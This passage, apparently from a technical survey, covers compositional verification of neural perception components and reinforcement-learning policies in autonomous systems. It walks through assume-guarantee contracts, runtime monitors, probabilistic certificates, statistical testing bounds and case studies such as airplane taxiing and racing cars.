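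The guarantee is just as hard to write. A pedestrian detector is correct if it reports a pedestrian exactly when there is one, so a formal guarantee would need a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Seshia and colleagues consider such a definition extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. Engineers usually have only a set of labelled images, which specifies the right answer for those images and no others. In a 2020 revision of the paper, they summed up the problem as "Compositional verification requires compositional specification".

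Some learned systems also have no obvious way to be divided into components. If one network finds the lane and an ordinary program steers, the lane position passes between them, and an engineer can write a contract about it. A policy trained end to end turns images directly into steering commands. It may compute something like the lane position in its inner layers, but training doesn't require this, and retraining may change where and how it does so.

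### Can the reward serve as the specification?

The reward used to train a reinforcement learning policy suggests its purpose, but even a well-chosen reward doesn't give other components a guarantee they can use. The office robot showed that the best policy for a reward can still break a rule. A high average score isn't a guarantee either. Suppose two delivery robots average 95 points per run. One earns 95 every time, while the other earns 100 in 95% of runs and crashes in the rest, earning nothing. A component that relies on the robot not crashing can work only with the first, but the average score doesn't distinguish them. The score also comes without an assumption, because it is an average over the training environment and doesn't show which other environments would leave it unchanged.

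Another option is to write the specification in temporal logic and train the policy to maximize the probability of satisfying it. Typically, a program translates the formula into an automaton that tracks progress during a run, and the learner earns reward when the automaton advances. The component then has a written guarantee, but someone still has to determine how often the trained policy satisfies it.

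Ideally, training would provide the contract's guarantee. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee fixes the number of samples in advance, based on the size of the MDP and the accuracy required. After that many samples, the policy must be close to the best possible one with high probability, whatever the MDP's transition probabilities are. Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan proved in 2021 that no learning algorithm can provide a PAC guarantee for safety properties in general. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in the same year that a temporal-logic formula allows such a guarantee only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds.

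Suppose a robot must patrol one of two corridors forever without falling. One corridor is safe. In the other, the robot falls with probability one in a million at each step, so it is certain to fall eventually. But if it practises for 10,000 steps in each corridor, there is a 99% chance that it never falls and so has no basis for choosing between them. Practising longer solves the problem for these two corridors, but for any fixed number of steps there is another pair where the risk is too small to show up.

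Several restrictions avoid the problem:

- **A deadline.** If the robot patrols for only 100 steps, the wrong corridor raises the probability of a fall by just 0.0001, so a wrong choice hardly matters.
- **Discounting.** Giving less weight to later violations has a similar effect.
- **A known minimum probability.** If every possible event has a probability of at least 0.01, a dangerous corridor would produce no fall in 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time.

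A contract based on training samples needs a deadline, discounting or an explicit assumption about rare events. None of these is needed if the transition probabilities are known, because a model checker can then calculate the result directly.

### Specify the whole system and work backwards

In the October 2017 version of their paper, Seshia and colleagues suggested that formally specifying the learned component may be unnecessary. The whole system is much easier to specify. For example, engineers can require that the car always keep a minimum distance from other objects without mentioning a network or images. They can then work out what the network has to do for the car to meet this requirement. Seshia called this approach "compositional verification without compositional specification" in a report that year.

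*Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS* (Seshia, 2017), a talk on the same work, applied it to the emergency braking system. A search program looks twice for situations in which the car gets too close to an obstacle, once assuming that the image classifier is always right and once assuming that it is always wrong. The classifier's output matters only in situations where the two results differ. A second program then varies the brightness and the other car's position within those situations to find images that the real network misclassifies. It found some errors that were probably harmless and one that was a real hazard.

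This method can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed an assume-guarantee approach with contracts on a network's inputs and outputs, but left open how these contracts would imply that the whole system is safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) closes this gap by deriving an assumption about the network's outputs alone.

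### Keeping an airplane on the taxiway

The case study is an experimental system that steers an airplane along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest model, the plane is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and points left, straight or right, which gives nine combinations.

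Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the camera and the network out of the analysis:

1. They check the controller and the plane's dynamics with perfect estimates. This exposes errors that have nothing to do with the network, and here it found none.
2. They allow any estimate at any time, however wrong.
3. Much as with interface automata, they prune every state from which no choice of estimate can prevent an error. What is left is the weakest assumption about the estimates.

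The resulting requirement can be more lenient than "estimate the position correctly". Suppose the plane is on the right and points right. Only a left turn is safe, and the controller turns left for three of the nine estimates, so any of these is acceptable: "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". According to the frequencies that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured for TaxiNet, the network gets both position and heading right in this situation about 31% of the time, but gives one of the three acceptable estimates about 74% of the time. Requirements of this form can guide testing even when nobody can prove that the network meets them, and the industry partner uses them to help decide what to require of the network.

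The asymmetric rule also requires a proof that the camera and the network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible. Instead, they turn the assumption into a monitor on the plane that aborts the run as soon as an estimate violates the assumption.

The monitor can't compare the estimates with the plane's true position, because the estimates are the plane's only information about where it is. The monitor instead checks a second, stricter assumption that mentions only the estimates. This works because the model plane starts in the centre, pointing straight, and each command has exactly one outcome. The estimates determine the commands, which determine the plane's position. If a real plane skidded or drifted in the wind, the position inferred from the estimates would be wrong, and the monitor could let an unsafe command through. The proof also doesn't cover what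 happens after the monitor aborts.

The assumptions were small compared with the controller and dynamics. In the nine-combination model, the controller and dynamics had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 distance intervals instead of three, the controller and dynamics had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

To estimate how often the monitor would stop the plane, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and used the results in a probabilistic model. The plane is safe in the model, but the probability that the monitor stops it approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This probability rises more slowly when the network is more accurate.

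In this example, the monitor doesn't distinguish between estimates that lead to the same command, so an equivalent filter could check the commands instead. In reinforcement learning, a filter that blocks a policy's unsafe actions is called a shield. It can also be used with a policy trained end to end, which produces no estimates to check. Păsăreanu and colleagues prefer to check the estimates where they exist, because this can catch an error earlier.

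### Measuring the network's mistakes, one scenario at a time

The worst-case analysis cannot measure how safe the plane would be without the monitor. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2024) describes probabilistic abstractions as an alternative. For each true position, engineers count how often the network produces each estimate on a set of test images. These frequencies replace the camera and the network in the model. The controller's response is fixed, so the model has no open choices and a model checker can calculate the probability of an error.

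A single set of frequencies can hide large differences between conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Among the dark images in which the plane was on the centre line and pointed straight, the network got both position and heading right for 499, but for 621 it got only the position right, estimating that the plane pointed to one side.

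Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. They summarise each scenario with a vector b, which gives the probability of an error from each starting state, and a matrix A, which gives the probability of reaching each final state without an error. If scenario 2 follows scenario 1, the combined matrix is A1A2 and the combined error vector is b1 + A1b2. They need to analyse each scenario only once, whatever sequences it appears in.

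The table shows the highest error probability for two scenarios in a row, if the plane starts on the centre line and points straight with probability at least 0.9.

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

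Watson and colleagues prove a rule for sequences of any length and order, because an operator may not know in advance how the light will change. They look for a condition on the starting distribution that every scenario preserves, as long as no error occurs. If each scenario then causes an error with probability at most ε, the probability of an error in k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With bright scenarios only, the rule works for ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 10% for ten scenarios. If bright and dark scenarios can alternate freely, ε must be 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five.

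Their other case study is a simulated race car that estimates its position from 21 laser distance readings. The scenarios are types of track segment. From a good starting position, the probability of an error was at most 0.069 for four right turns and 0.338 for four left turns, and it was zero to two decimal places for four straight segments. The controller handles every type of segment safely when its position estimates are perfect and the car enters pointing straight ahead, so the difference comes from the network. Given this result, a team could restrict the car to clockwise tracks until the network improves.

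These calculations treat the measured frequencies as exact, although each comes from a finite number of images. They also assume that the probability of each estimate depends only on the condition and the plane's approximate position, with a fresh random draw at every step. Real errors can persist because successive images look alike. A network that is wrong 30% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of making five errors in a row if the errors are independent, but the chance could be as high as 30% if the same shadow misleads it every time. Watson and colleagues write that their error probabilities should be taken "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly abstract.

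### Contracts about a simulated world

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to describe images by using contracts about the scene in front of the camera. The tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random driving scenes and other environments. The true distance to the car ahead, the car's width and the weather are all available in a simulator, so a contract can refer to them. A perception contract might treat the network as a black box and require only that its estimate of the distance be within 0.1 metres of the true one.

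The user divides the system into components, gives each a contract, and supplies one of three kinds of evidence for it. Simulated tests give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, at a chosen level of confidence. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, establishes that the contract always holds. The user can also assume a contract, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it. ScenicProver combines the evidence, without assuming that failures are independent, and records where each part came from. After retraining a component, engineers need new evidence only for that component.

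The main case study is an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser and a camera, which uses the median of their three distance estimates. The radar's guarantee applies if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's applies in clear weather. When both apply, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate too, however inaccurate the camera's estimate is. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The proof covers 35% of the scenes, so they could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%.

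After eight hours of simulation, the lower bound on the probability of accurate perception was 95.59%. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified with probability at least 99%, which gives 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1, or 94.59%, for the whole system. Testing perception in all conditions for the same amount of time gave 91.55%. They report that their method achieved a better bound in 15 minutes than this baseline did in eight hours.

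However, their test counts make the size of this gain doubtful. Perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%) in the tests that covered all conditions, and in 197 of 3,643 (5.4%) in the tests that left out the guaranteed conditions. If perception never fails in the guaranteed conditions, the overall failure rate should be about 3.6%, and the difference from 6.1% is too large to be due to chance. Either the simulated sensors sometimes break the guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two sets of tests differed in some other way. If the failure rates had been consistent, leaving out the guaranteed conditions would have improved the bound by only about 0.2 percentage points.

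The comparison is clearer in a second case study, in which a drone flies along a wall in the wind. Neither method found any failures in eight hours. Full testing completed 1,752 runs, for a lower bound of 99.61%. The compositional method completed 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 scenes as successes because the proof covered them, which raised the bound to 99.81%. The gain depends on assumptions about the position sensors and how accurately the drone follows commands.

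Neither case study included a trained network. The braking system's "camera" is the true distance plus a little random noise. ScenicProver can test a trained network in the same way, but the results so far don't show how useful the contracts would be for one. The contracts are also hard to monitor after deployment, because a real car has no access to the true distance.

### What if conditions differ from the test set?

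Frequencies from a test set may not hold anywhere else. Watson and colleagues' results for bright and dark images provide no bound for fog, snow or a taxiway with different markings. To handle more conditions, they model each one separately and allow them to occur in any order. But an expert still has to list the conditions and supply representative data for each. A gradual change, such as dusk, doesn't fit into a finite list, and Watson and colleagues leave it to future work. In ScenicProver, the user writes down the distribution of scenes, so others can at least inspect and criticise it. However, the guarantee applies only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

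In the worst-case method, Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the assumption without using any images, so a change in lighting cannot invalidate it. They chose this pessimistic approach because even accurate networks can fail badly when conditions change. They use the 11,108 images only to estimate how often the monitor will stop the plane. If those images are unrepresentative, the plane may stop far more often than expected, but it will still be safe as long as the models of the controller and the plane's movement are correct.

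## How can one prove that a single learned policy keeps its promise?

Once a learned policy has a contract, someone must show that the policy meets it. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered such a proof infeasible for their camera-based taxiing system, but proofs are more realistic for policies that receive only a few numbers, such as a position, a heading and a speed. Engineers can compute a set that contains every state the policy might lead to, find a function that bounds the probability of failure, or run the policy many times and count the failures.

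### Bounding what a network can output

A neural network verifier tries to prove that every input in a given set makes the network produce an output that meets a given condition. In the most common network design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then applies an operation called ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The simplest method computes an interval for each neuron from the intervals of its inputs. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1). The first neuron lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so the method bounds the output between −1 and 3. The output is actually always 1, because both neurons change by the same amount as x changes. Better verifiers bound each neuron by linear functions of the input, here x + 2 and x + 1, and subtracting one from the other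 gives exactly 1.

Linear bounds are exact for a neuron whose sum x keeps the same sign on the whole input set, but they leave a gap for other neurons. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the best straight line above ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2, which is 0.5 too high at x = 0. The verifier can close the gap by treating x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 as separate cases, since the neuron is linear in each. This technique, called branch and bound, can settle many properties that the initial bounds cannot, but each neuron split this way may double the number of cases.

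*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on standard tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property concerns small changes to between one and all of the pixels in a single image.

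A policy's contract is usually harder to prove, because it must hold on a whole entry set (the states from which the policy may start) and not only close to one example. The competition's nearest equivalent is a group of 12 tasks about safety certificates for control systems, which must be valid everywhere in a bounded state space. Those networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 tasks and found half of the certificates invalid. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller. The network has six inputs and 275 parameters, but only two tools proved any of the 68 properties known to be true.

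Verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers output proofs that a separate program could check.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning between layers

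Deep networks can exhaust a verifier's memory. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, address this by splitting the network into components. Their tool, CoVeNN, combines the proofs about the components in the way Hoare's rule combines proofs about programs that run in sequence. The intermediate condition is an assumption about the values that pass from one component to the next. The verifier only has to hold one component in memory at a time.

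As usual, the difficulty lies in finding the assumption. In an example from the paper, two neurons connect the parts of a small network:

1. The verifier computes coarse bounds on them, −5 to 5 for one and −10 to 10 for the other. These are certainly true but too wide for the second part's proof to succeed.
2. CoVeNN searches for the extreme values that the neurons actually take, and finds −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. These ranges may be too narrow, because a search can miss something.
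3. It guesses ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, and asks the verifier to prove them.
4. The proof fails, but the attempt yields bounds that the verifier did establish, −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. With these, the second part's proof succeeds.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 properties of seven networks. It proved 95, using the verifier NeuralSAT on the individual parts. NeuralSAT alone proved 14 and α,β-CROWN alone proved 11; both failed mostly because they ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The deepest network had 110 layers, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties after splitting it into three parts. Without the refinement in steps 2 to 4, CoVeNN proved 45 of the 140 properties.

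This is a much larger gain than Cobleigh and his co-authors found for ordinary programs. Splitting a network is easier in some ways, because values flow in one direction, so there is no circular reasoning, and an assumption is just a range for each neuron at the cut. The comparison may overstate the gain a little, since Duong and colleagues did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would, and α,β-CROWN lacked full support for a layer type in some of the networks. All the properties concern small changes to one input. CoVeNN makes it possible to check deeper networks, but a policy's contract must also cover many steps of interaction with the world.

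### Following the policy through time

Engineers can check a policy in use with reachability analysis, which requires a model of the dynamics, meaning how the state changes after each action. They start with the entry set, bound the actions the policy can choose there, and then bound the states those actions can lead to. The resulting set is the starting set for the next step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the number of steps checked.

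The sets have to be over-approximations, which contain every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones, because exact sets become too complicated to store. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) relates the complexity of the exact sets to the number of neurons whose sums can have either sign. This number depends on the size of the network, the size of the initial set and the number of steps.

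Over-approximation is harmless in small amounts but can compound. Suppose a robot follows a line and starts at most 1 cm from it. At each step, the policy corrects a tenth of the deviation, so a deviation x becomes x − 0.1x = 0.9x. After 100 steps, the robot is less than a micrometre from the line.

Now suppose the verifier bounds the policy and the dynamics separately. The deviation lies between −1 and 1 cm, and the correction between −0.1 and 0.1 cm. Adding the two ranges gives −1.1 to 1.1 cm, because the separate bounds include the case where a robot to the right of the line steers further right. The computed range therefore grows by 10% a step, while the true deviation shrinks by 10%. After 50 steps the bound is 1.2 metres, and after 100 steps it is 138 metres. The verifier can't rule out a collision with anything nearby, even though the robot is almost on the line.

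In this example, linear bounds that keep the correction tied to the deviation would solve the problem. With nonlinear dynamics and a real network, some error remains at each step. Analysing several steps at once can reduce it, because the set no longer has to be enlarged to a simple shape after each one, but this makes each problem larger. Cutting the initial set into smaller pieces can also help, but dividing each of six state variables into ten ranges gives a million pieces. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes this kind of growth as reachability analysis's curse of dimensionality.

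In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply the methods of network verifiers to the whole loop of policy and dynamics. They join a copy of the policy and dynamics for each step into a single graph, and replace each nonlinear part of the dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds. A branch-and-bound algorithm called CLIPPER then splits neurons or refines the bounds on the dynamics, whichever seems more useful, while keeping track of connections between steps. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but write that existing solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

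The benchmarks in the annual competition for such tools give an idea of the current scale. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 benchmarks, which four tools attempted. Three of them are:

| System | Policy network | Time to cover | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | 10 |
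| Simple model of a car | 1 layer of 500 neurons | 10 s | 50 |

The first of these networks has fewer than 2,000 parameters. The initial sets are also small. In the third benchmark, the car has to travel about 10 units, but its starting position varies by only 0.05 in each direction. The 2026 competition reused the 2025 benchmarks, and Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, that results were comparable to those of 2024. By this measure, closed-loop verification has advanced more slowly than verification of networks alone.

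An invariant avoids the growth over time. For the robot on the line, a natural one is "the deviation is at most 1 cm". It's enough to show that one step from any such state leads to another such state, and the crude method can do this if it treats the two sides of the line separately. On the right, the deviation is between 0 and 1 cm and the correction moves the robot between 0 and 0.1 cm to the left, so the new deviation is between −0.1 and 1 cm. The left side is a mirror image. These two checks prove that the robot stays safe forever, because the error of one step never enters the next. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2024) uses invariants this way for infinite horizons. But somebody has to find the invariant, and no useful one exists if rare gusts of wind can push the robot any distance.

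### A function that falls on average

For systems with random disturbances, engineers can look for a function that assigns each state a level of danger and falls on average as the policy runs. Probability theorists call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, give the conditions for a certificate C, following earlier work by Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues. The aim is to prove that the policy reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states with probability at least ρ. C is never negative, and:

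- C is at most 1 in every initial state.
- C is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- In every other state outside the target where C is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value after one step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

To see why this is enough, suppose each run stops when it reaches the target or when C reaches 1/(1 − ρ), whichever happens first. Until then C falls on average, so its expected value at the stopping point is at most its initial value, which is at most 1. Let p be the probability that a run stops because C has reached 1/(1 − ρ). These runs contribute at least p/(1 − ρ) to the expected value and the others contribute at least 0, so p/(1 − ρ) ≤ 1 and p ≤ 1 − ρ. Because C starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least ε per step on average, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, and a run stops with probability 1. Therefore, with probability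 at least ρ, the run stops at the target without having entered an unsafe state.

Similarly, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, cannot borrow and loses money on average has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 dollars.

Suppose a robot starts at position 1 in a corridor with the goal at position 0 and a hole at position 5. At each step, the policy moves it one position towards the goal with probability 0.8, and it slips one position towards the hole with probability 0.2. Let C = 2^(k−1) at position k, so C is 1 at the start and 16 at the hole. The expected value of C after a step is 0.8 × C/2 + 0.2 × 2C = 0.8C, so C falls by at least 0.2 per step on average. The robot therefore falls into the hole with probability at most 1/16, or about 6%, and the run lasts at most five steps on average.

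The true probability of falling in is about 0.3%. A steeper certificate gives a tighter bound: with 3.9 in place of 2, C still decreases on average, and the bound is 0.43%. Checking either certificate takes one calculation at each of the four positions between the goal and the hole, however long the robot wanders.

A certificate also bounds the probability of failure from starting states that the engineer did not plan for. By the same argument, the bound doubles for a run that begins where C is 2. In the corridor, a start at position 2 gives a bound of 1/8. Certificates are convenient for contracts because any set of states where C is low enough can serve as an entry set.

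Nobody can guess such a function for a realistic policy, so researchers train a second neural network to be the certificate. Lutz and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which a learner adjusts the network until it meets the three conditions on a sample of states. A verifier then divides the state space into cells and tries to prove the conditions for every state in each cell, using interval bounds and limits on how quickly the functions can change. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the conditions hold in a cell, the verifier splits it. If the verifier finds a violation, the learner trains on the states in that cell and the loop starts again. The loop ends when it produces a valid certificate or time runs out. If time runs out, the policy may still be safe.

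When the original policy is hard to certify, the learner can change the policy as well as the certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) aims to train the two together for continuous-time systems, using a bound of the same form.

The main limit is the number of cells. A grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 10^12 in six. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint. Lutz and colleagues' test environment has only two, the robot's coordinates in a building with nine rooms. Training and checking a certificate from scratch there took about 15 minutes on average with a powerful graphics card. The six-dimensional certificates in the network verification competition are easier to check because they leave out the expectation over random disturbances. The method also needs a model of the dynamics that includes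 the distribution of the disturbances, and the proof holds only if that model is right.

### Counting failures

Testing avoids most of these limits. It requires only a simulator or the real system, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. The runs must be independent and start from states drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

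Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives a bound for any observed success rate. If a policy succeeds in a fraction s of n runs, then with confidence 1 − δ its true success probability is at least

s − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the term after the minus sign is 0.012. A policy that succeeded in 99% of the runs therefore succeeds at least 97.8% of the time. Hoeffding's bound is loose for very reliable policies, because it allows for the larger random variation of a policy that fails half the time. Using it to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million runs, even if none failed.

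A direct calculation does much better when there are no failures. A policy that fails with probability q completes n runs without failing with probability (1 − q)^n. If this is below 0.05, a policy that bad would probably have failed at least once. Reaching that threshold takes about 3/q runs, or 29,956 for q = 1/10,000. A single failure raises that number to about 47,000. If each run lasts a minute, 30,000 runs take about three weeks on one robot. In simulation they may take an hour, but then the result holds only for the simulator.

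These bounds apply to the average over the starts that the tester sampled, but a contract covers every start in the entry set, so a policy can meet the bound and still break the contract. Suppose a robot's policy fails only when position, heading, speed, load and battery charge are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If the tester draws each value independently and evenly from its range, this happens in one start out of 100,000, and 30,000 test runs have a 74% chance of including no such start. The tester would then conclude that the policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs, which is correct for starts drawn this way.

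In the finished system, however, another component decides where the policy starts. If the previous policy always hands over the robot moving fast, at an angle and close to the wall, with a full load and a low battery, every run fails. More test runs would reduce the average further but would not help in this case.

The test result carries over if the new starts are not too concentrated. If no region of the entry set is more than K times as likely in use as it was in the tests, the failure probability is at most K times as high. With K = 5, a rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes at most 1 in 2,000. In the robot's case, K is 100,000 and the bound is useless. A tester could instead cover the entry set with a fine grid of starts, but would need to know that nearby starts behave alike. The number of grid points also grows with the number of dimensions, as the number of cells in a certificate does.

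Searching for the worst case does not prove that a property holds either. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, spreads sample inputs evenly, then uses optimisation to look for violations near the most extreme outputs. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds, a result its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". It found all six invalid control certificates, but the organisers penalised it for two wrong answers on 21 properties of image-generating networks with only five inputs.

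### What survives when the policy changes?

If a retrained policy meets the old contract, the proofs about the other components still hold, but someone has to prove that it meets the contract.

A reachability proof depends on the network's weights, so engineers normally have to repeat the whole computation whenever the weights change. They can prepare for small updates by verifying a range of weights in advance. Ladner and colleagues mention that the newest version of the NNV tool supports this. The proof then covers any new network whose weights stay in the range. But wider ranges give looser bounds, and retraining may change some weights a lot.

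Certificates have an advantage here because only one of their three conditions, the one about falling on average, depends on the policy. The same function can therefore often certify the new policy after that condition is rechecked. In the corridor, suppose retraining lowers the probability of moving towards the goal from 0.8 to 0.75. The certificate based on 2 remains valid, because its expected value after a step is now 0.875C. It works for any policy that moves towards the goal with probability greater than two thirds. The steeper certificate, based on 3.9, gives a tighter bound but fails once this probability drops below about 0.796, so a team that expects to retrain often may prefer a looser bound.

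For a neural policy, engineers could measure this room by how far the new policy's actions can differ from the old ones. If the old certificate falls by more than necessary at each step, and the new actions are close enough to the old ones everywhere, the certificate must still fall. Engineers could use a network verifier to show that the two networks give similar outputs. The second version of the competition's specification format, released in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks.

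Lutz and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the policy stays the same but the world changes in a known region, for example because someone spilled water on the floor. Their method, VeRecycle, assumes nothing about what happens there and treats entering the region as a failure. If C is at least c throughout the region, with c ≥ 1, a run enters it with probability at most 1/c. The new guarantee is therefore the lower of the old one and 1 − 1/c. In one example, a policy takes a robot from one room to the next with a certified probability of 0.88. After an obstacle appears in a third room, the guarantee drops to 0.70, although the robot seldom goes near that room.

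Finding the lowest value of C in a region takes far less work than training a new certificate. Across 63 combinations of a task and a changed room, VeRecycle cut computation by a factor of about 1,000 compared with retraining from scratch, and its guarantees were better on average. Retraining from the old certificate gave still higher guarantees on average and took about a tenth of the time needed from scratch, but it was much slower than VeRecycle. VeRecycle fails if the changed region includes states where C is below 1, and does poorly if the original certificate is needlessly low in places the robot rarely visits.

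The same argument covers a policy that changes only in a known region, because the argument depends on how the policy and the world behave together. Engineers could confine the effects of retraining by keeping the old network and switching to the new one only inside the region they want to improve. They would then need to recheck the falling condition only in that region, and if it held there, the original guarantee would still hold.

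Retraining a policy invalidates its earlier test results, since every run used the old policy. Repeated retraining also weakens the statistics. A policy that fails exactly once in 10,000 runs on average has a 5% chance of completing the 29,956-run test without a failure. If a team trains 20 such policies and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the team will deploy that one. To keep 95% confidence over 20 attempts, the team can require 99.75% confidence in each test, which raises the number of failure-free runs from about 30,000 to about 60,000 for every new version.

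## What happens when learned policies run one after another?

Compositional verification of learned policies has made the most progress with policies that run in sequence. Only one policy acts at a time, and it affects the next only through the state in which it stops. A contract between them therefore only has to describe the states in which one may end and the next may begin. This is close to Hoare's rule for sequential programs, with the contract serving as the condition that must hold between one program and the next.

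### A failure that separate tests miss

Suppose an office robot uses policy A to drive to a doorway and policy B to go through it. When engineers test the policies separately, A reaches the doorway in every run, and B succeeds 99% of the time from starting positions like those in its training. Multiplying the two rates gives 99% for the pair.

But B always gets stuck if it starts with the robot pressed against the door frame. Fewer than one in 100 training starts are like this, so these failures barely affect B's average. A tends to cut the corner, and 10% of its runs end against the frame. The pair therefore fails at least 10% of the time, ten times as often as the multiplication suggests.

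The engineers could train and test B on the states in which A actually ends. That would help this pair, but they would have to retest B whenever someone retrained A or ran B after a different policy.

A more durable solution is to replace B's average with a bound for every state in its entry set:

- From every state in A's entry set, A ends in B's entry set with probability at least a.
- From every state in B's entry set, B succeeds with probability at least b.
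- Therefore A followed by B succeeds with probability at least a × b from every state in A's entry set.

B's chance of success is at least b from every state in the entry set, so its average over the states where A ends in that set is also at least b. The bounds for A and B can therefore be multiplied even if their failures aren't independent, whereas multiplying bounds for components that run in parallel requires independence. The state must, however, include everything that matters for B. If A sometimes drains the battery and the state doesn't record the charge, the bound for B may be wrong.

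In the example, the engineers would have to choose whether B's entry set includes positions against the frame. If it does, b is zero. If it doesn't, b may be 0.99, but a is only 0.9. The problem shows up in the calculation either way. A larger entry set makes A's task easier but the proof about B harder, which is the same trade-off as the one between weak and strong assumptions in the asymmetric rule.

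Long chains need very reliable policies. For five subtasks and an overall success probability of 0.95, each policy must succeed with probability about 0.99, since 0.99^5 is 0.951. Twenty subtasks would need about 0.9974 each. The targets don't have to be equal. If one of the five policies can only reach 0.97, the other four need about 0.995 each.

### Proving the handover for any track

When the dynamics are deterministic, a proof can show that every handover works. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, did this for a simulation of a small autonomous racing car. Their tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each kind has an entry region and an exit region, and the proof has two parts:

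- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every state in an exit region is also in the entry region of the next segment, whichever kind it is.

By induction, a car that starts in an entry region completes one segment after another without ever hitting a wall. Because the second condition holds for every pair of segment kinds, the result covers any track made from these segments, even if the designers don't know the track in advance.

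A program found candidate regions by running the car from random starts and recording where each run ended or crashed. It then looked for the smallest boxes such that no entry box contained a start that led to a crash, and every run that started in an entry box ended in the corresponding exit box. Because the boxes were based on a sample of runs, a verifier still had to check every state in them.

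To be in the resulting entry region, the car had to be within a band 8 cm wide on a 1.5-metre-wide track, heading within about a quarter of a degree of the right direction and travelling at exactly 2.4 m/s. The verifier used slightly larger regions to allow for its own approximations. Such small regions are enough because the controllers bring the car back to nearly the same line after each segment. Ivanov and colleagues had designed the reward partly to encourage this, and needed three or four rounds with different rewards before the proof succeeded.

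The car has no map and can't observe its own position. A separate network classifies the segment from laser distance readings and selects a controller. The classification is sometimes wrong, for example when a corner is still out of range. The proof covers this network and all the controllers together, and shows that the car gets through each segment even when the classification is wrong.

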